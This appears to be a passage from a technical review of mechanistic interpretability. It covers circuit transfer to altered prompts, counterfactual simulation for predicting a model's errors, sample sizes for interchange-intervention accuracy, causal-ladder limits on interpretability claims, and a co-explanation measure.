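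Some circuits also work well on inputs they were not fitted on. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tested an agreement circuit on six altered versions of a template. The circuit scored 83% on the original and 81–88% on most of the altered versions. The exception was a version with an adverb before the verb, a small change that a researcher could easily have left out of the test.

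A circuit's failure to transfer can help predict where a model will fail. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compared arithmetic problems in a format that models handle well with the same problems in three verbal formats. When the circuit from the first format did not carry over to a verbal one, the ability to solve the problems did not either, but a shared circuit did not guarantee a correct answer.

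### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

An accurate explanation of how a model reaches correct answers should help predict when the model will make mistakes. Huang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a method called *counterfactual simulation*. They took the value of a causal variable from a new prompt and swapped it into prompts the model had already answered correctly. If the outputs changed as the model's answer to the new prompt implied, the model had probably reached that answer in its usual way, and the method predicted that the answer was correct. This prediction doesn't require knowing the right answer to the new prompt.

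They compared this with the model's confidence and with a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the last token of the prompt. They fitted every method on familiar prompts, then changed the prompts in ways that lowered the model's accuracy. The table covers five of the ten changes. Each score is the probability that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. For confidence, the table shows the best of four versions.

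| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices between two bounds, new currency symbol | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Indirect object identification, Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Countries of cities, unusual examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions, misleading fifth option | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
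| Instruction not to discuss Harry Potter, rephrased | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation was best in eight of the ten changed settings. The price task shows why testing on familiar inputs is not enough. On that task, the probe scored 0.96 on familiar prompts, ahead of counterfactual simulation at 0.91, but a new currency symbol cut the probe's score to 0.63. The probe had presumably learned signs of a correct answer that the model did not use to produce that answer.

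Sites with higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but this pattern did not hold when IIA was close to 1. Some sites in early layers had high IIA but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. Between two sites with equally high IIA, they would prefer the one that predicts mistakes better.

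Counterfactual simulation had the smallest advantage over confidence on the exam questions, where the causal model described the least. It covered only how the language model selects an option, not how it works out algebra or international law. On familiar versions of these questions, confidence did slightly better, 0.81 to 0.79.

Counterfactual simulation needs several extra runs for every new prompt. Huang and colleagues measured how well confidence worked for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but lacked the computing power to try counterfactual simulation on it. They also tested only changes that left each task intact. Their results show that a causal variable can remain useful when the wording changes, but give little evidence about tasks for which nobody has written a causal model.

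### How many swaps a claim needs

Even for a fixed set of prompts, IIA is only an estimate. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts standard statistical guarantees to such tests. If a researcher draws the swaps independently and decides on their number beforehand, the measured IIA will be within *ε* of the true average with probability at least 1 − *δ*, provided that

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

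A margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence requires 738 swaps, and a margin of 0.01 requires 18,445. Model size doesn't appear in the formula, so testing a model with 405 billion weights takes no more swaps than testing a network with 16 units, though each swap takes far more compute.

Researchers often check the score as they go and stop when it looks good. The formula does not hold in that case, because every check is another chance for a lucky result. Asiaee's simplest correction spreads the permitted 5% chance of error over all possible stopping points. At 1,000 swaps, this widens the margin from 0.043 to 0.095.

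In a more efficient version, an imaginary gambler bets against each possible value of the true average with every new swap. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, so the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. The method rules out any value against which the gambler wins that much. It is more efficient when scores vary little. Establishing that a 13-head circuit in GPT-2 Small recovers at least 90% of the normal behavior on average took 102 tests with this method, compared with 1,875 with the simpler one.

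Choosing the best of many sites requires another correction. Dividing the 5% error rate equally among Alpaca's 2,560 layer and token combinations raises the number of swaps needed for a margin of 0.05 from 738 to 2,308 per site. This number grows slowly as sites are added, but the total is almost six million swaps. Testing only the chosen site on fresh pairs would take far fewer.

These guarantees hold only for the kind of swap the researcher samples. Asiaee compared a digit-recognition network with a reduced version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The two networks agreed 99% of the time when each of those units had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Both figures correctly describe the same explanation, so an IIA is hard to interpret unless the researcher states which prompts and swaps it averages over. Taking more samples from one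 template narrows the margin of error only for that template.

### From the tested prompts to a general claim

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses Judea Pearl's causal ladder to separate claims that need different evidence. The first rung covers correlations, such as a probe's ability to predict from activations whether a model will refuse a request. The second covers the effects of interventions, such as whether changing those activations makes the model refuse more often on a set of prompts. The third covers what would have happened in a particular case, such as whether a specific change would have made the model refuse a harmful request that it answered.

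Interchange interventions belong on the second rung. They support the claim that a swap changes the output under the tested conditions, but not that the swapped part is the only mechanism or that it will matter for a new kind of harmful request.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers to see how often researchers go further than their evidence. In about half, the wording could suggest a stronger claim than the method supports. This pilot study judged claims largely by their verbs, and some researchers may use a word such as "encodes" by convention without intending the stronger meaning. Its results are therefore a better measure of ambiguous language than of false conclusions.

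Counterfactuals, the third rung of Pearl's causal ladder, may be less of an obstacle for neural networks than for medicine. A doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same time, but a researcher can rerun a network on exactly the same prompt with one activation changed. It is harder to know what the result implies for prompts that nobody has run. Causal inference has a theory of *transportability*, which states when an effect measured in one population should hold in another. Joshi and colleagues propose using it to predict where an intervention will work, but they leave developing such criteria for language models to future research.

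### Whether local explanations add up

Even a reliable causal model for each of a hundred tasks might not explain the language model, because the causal models would not show which mechanism operates on a new prompt or what happens when several operate at once. The pronoun study found rules that compete within a single sentence, and a hundred mechanisms have 4,950 pairs that could interact.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a measure, *co-explanation*, of what a mere collection lacks. It compares the probability that an explanation *E* gives to all the observations together with the product of the probabilities it gives to each one separately:

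$$\mathrm{CoEx}(E)=\log\frac{P(x_1,\ldots,x_n\mid E)}{P(x_1\mid E)\cdots P(x_n\mid E)}$$

Suppose an explanation implies that the network uses one subspace for two templates, so a swap is equally likely to work on both or on neither. The probability of success on both is then 1/2. With two unrelated explanations that each give success a probability of 1/2, it would be only 1/4. The shared explanation has a co-explanation of log 2, while the unrelated pair has zero.

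Some findings in language models connect tasks in this way. For example, Feucht and colleagues made successful swaps between month questions and ordinary sums. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than two high scores from separate searches, because the swaps could have failed even if both local explanations were correct.
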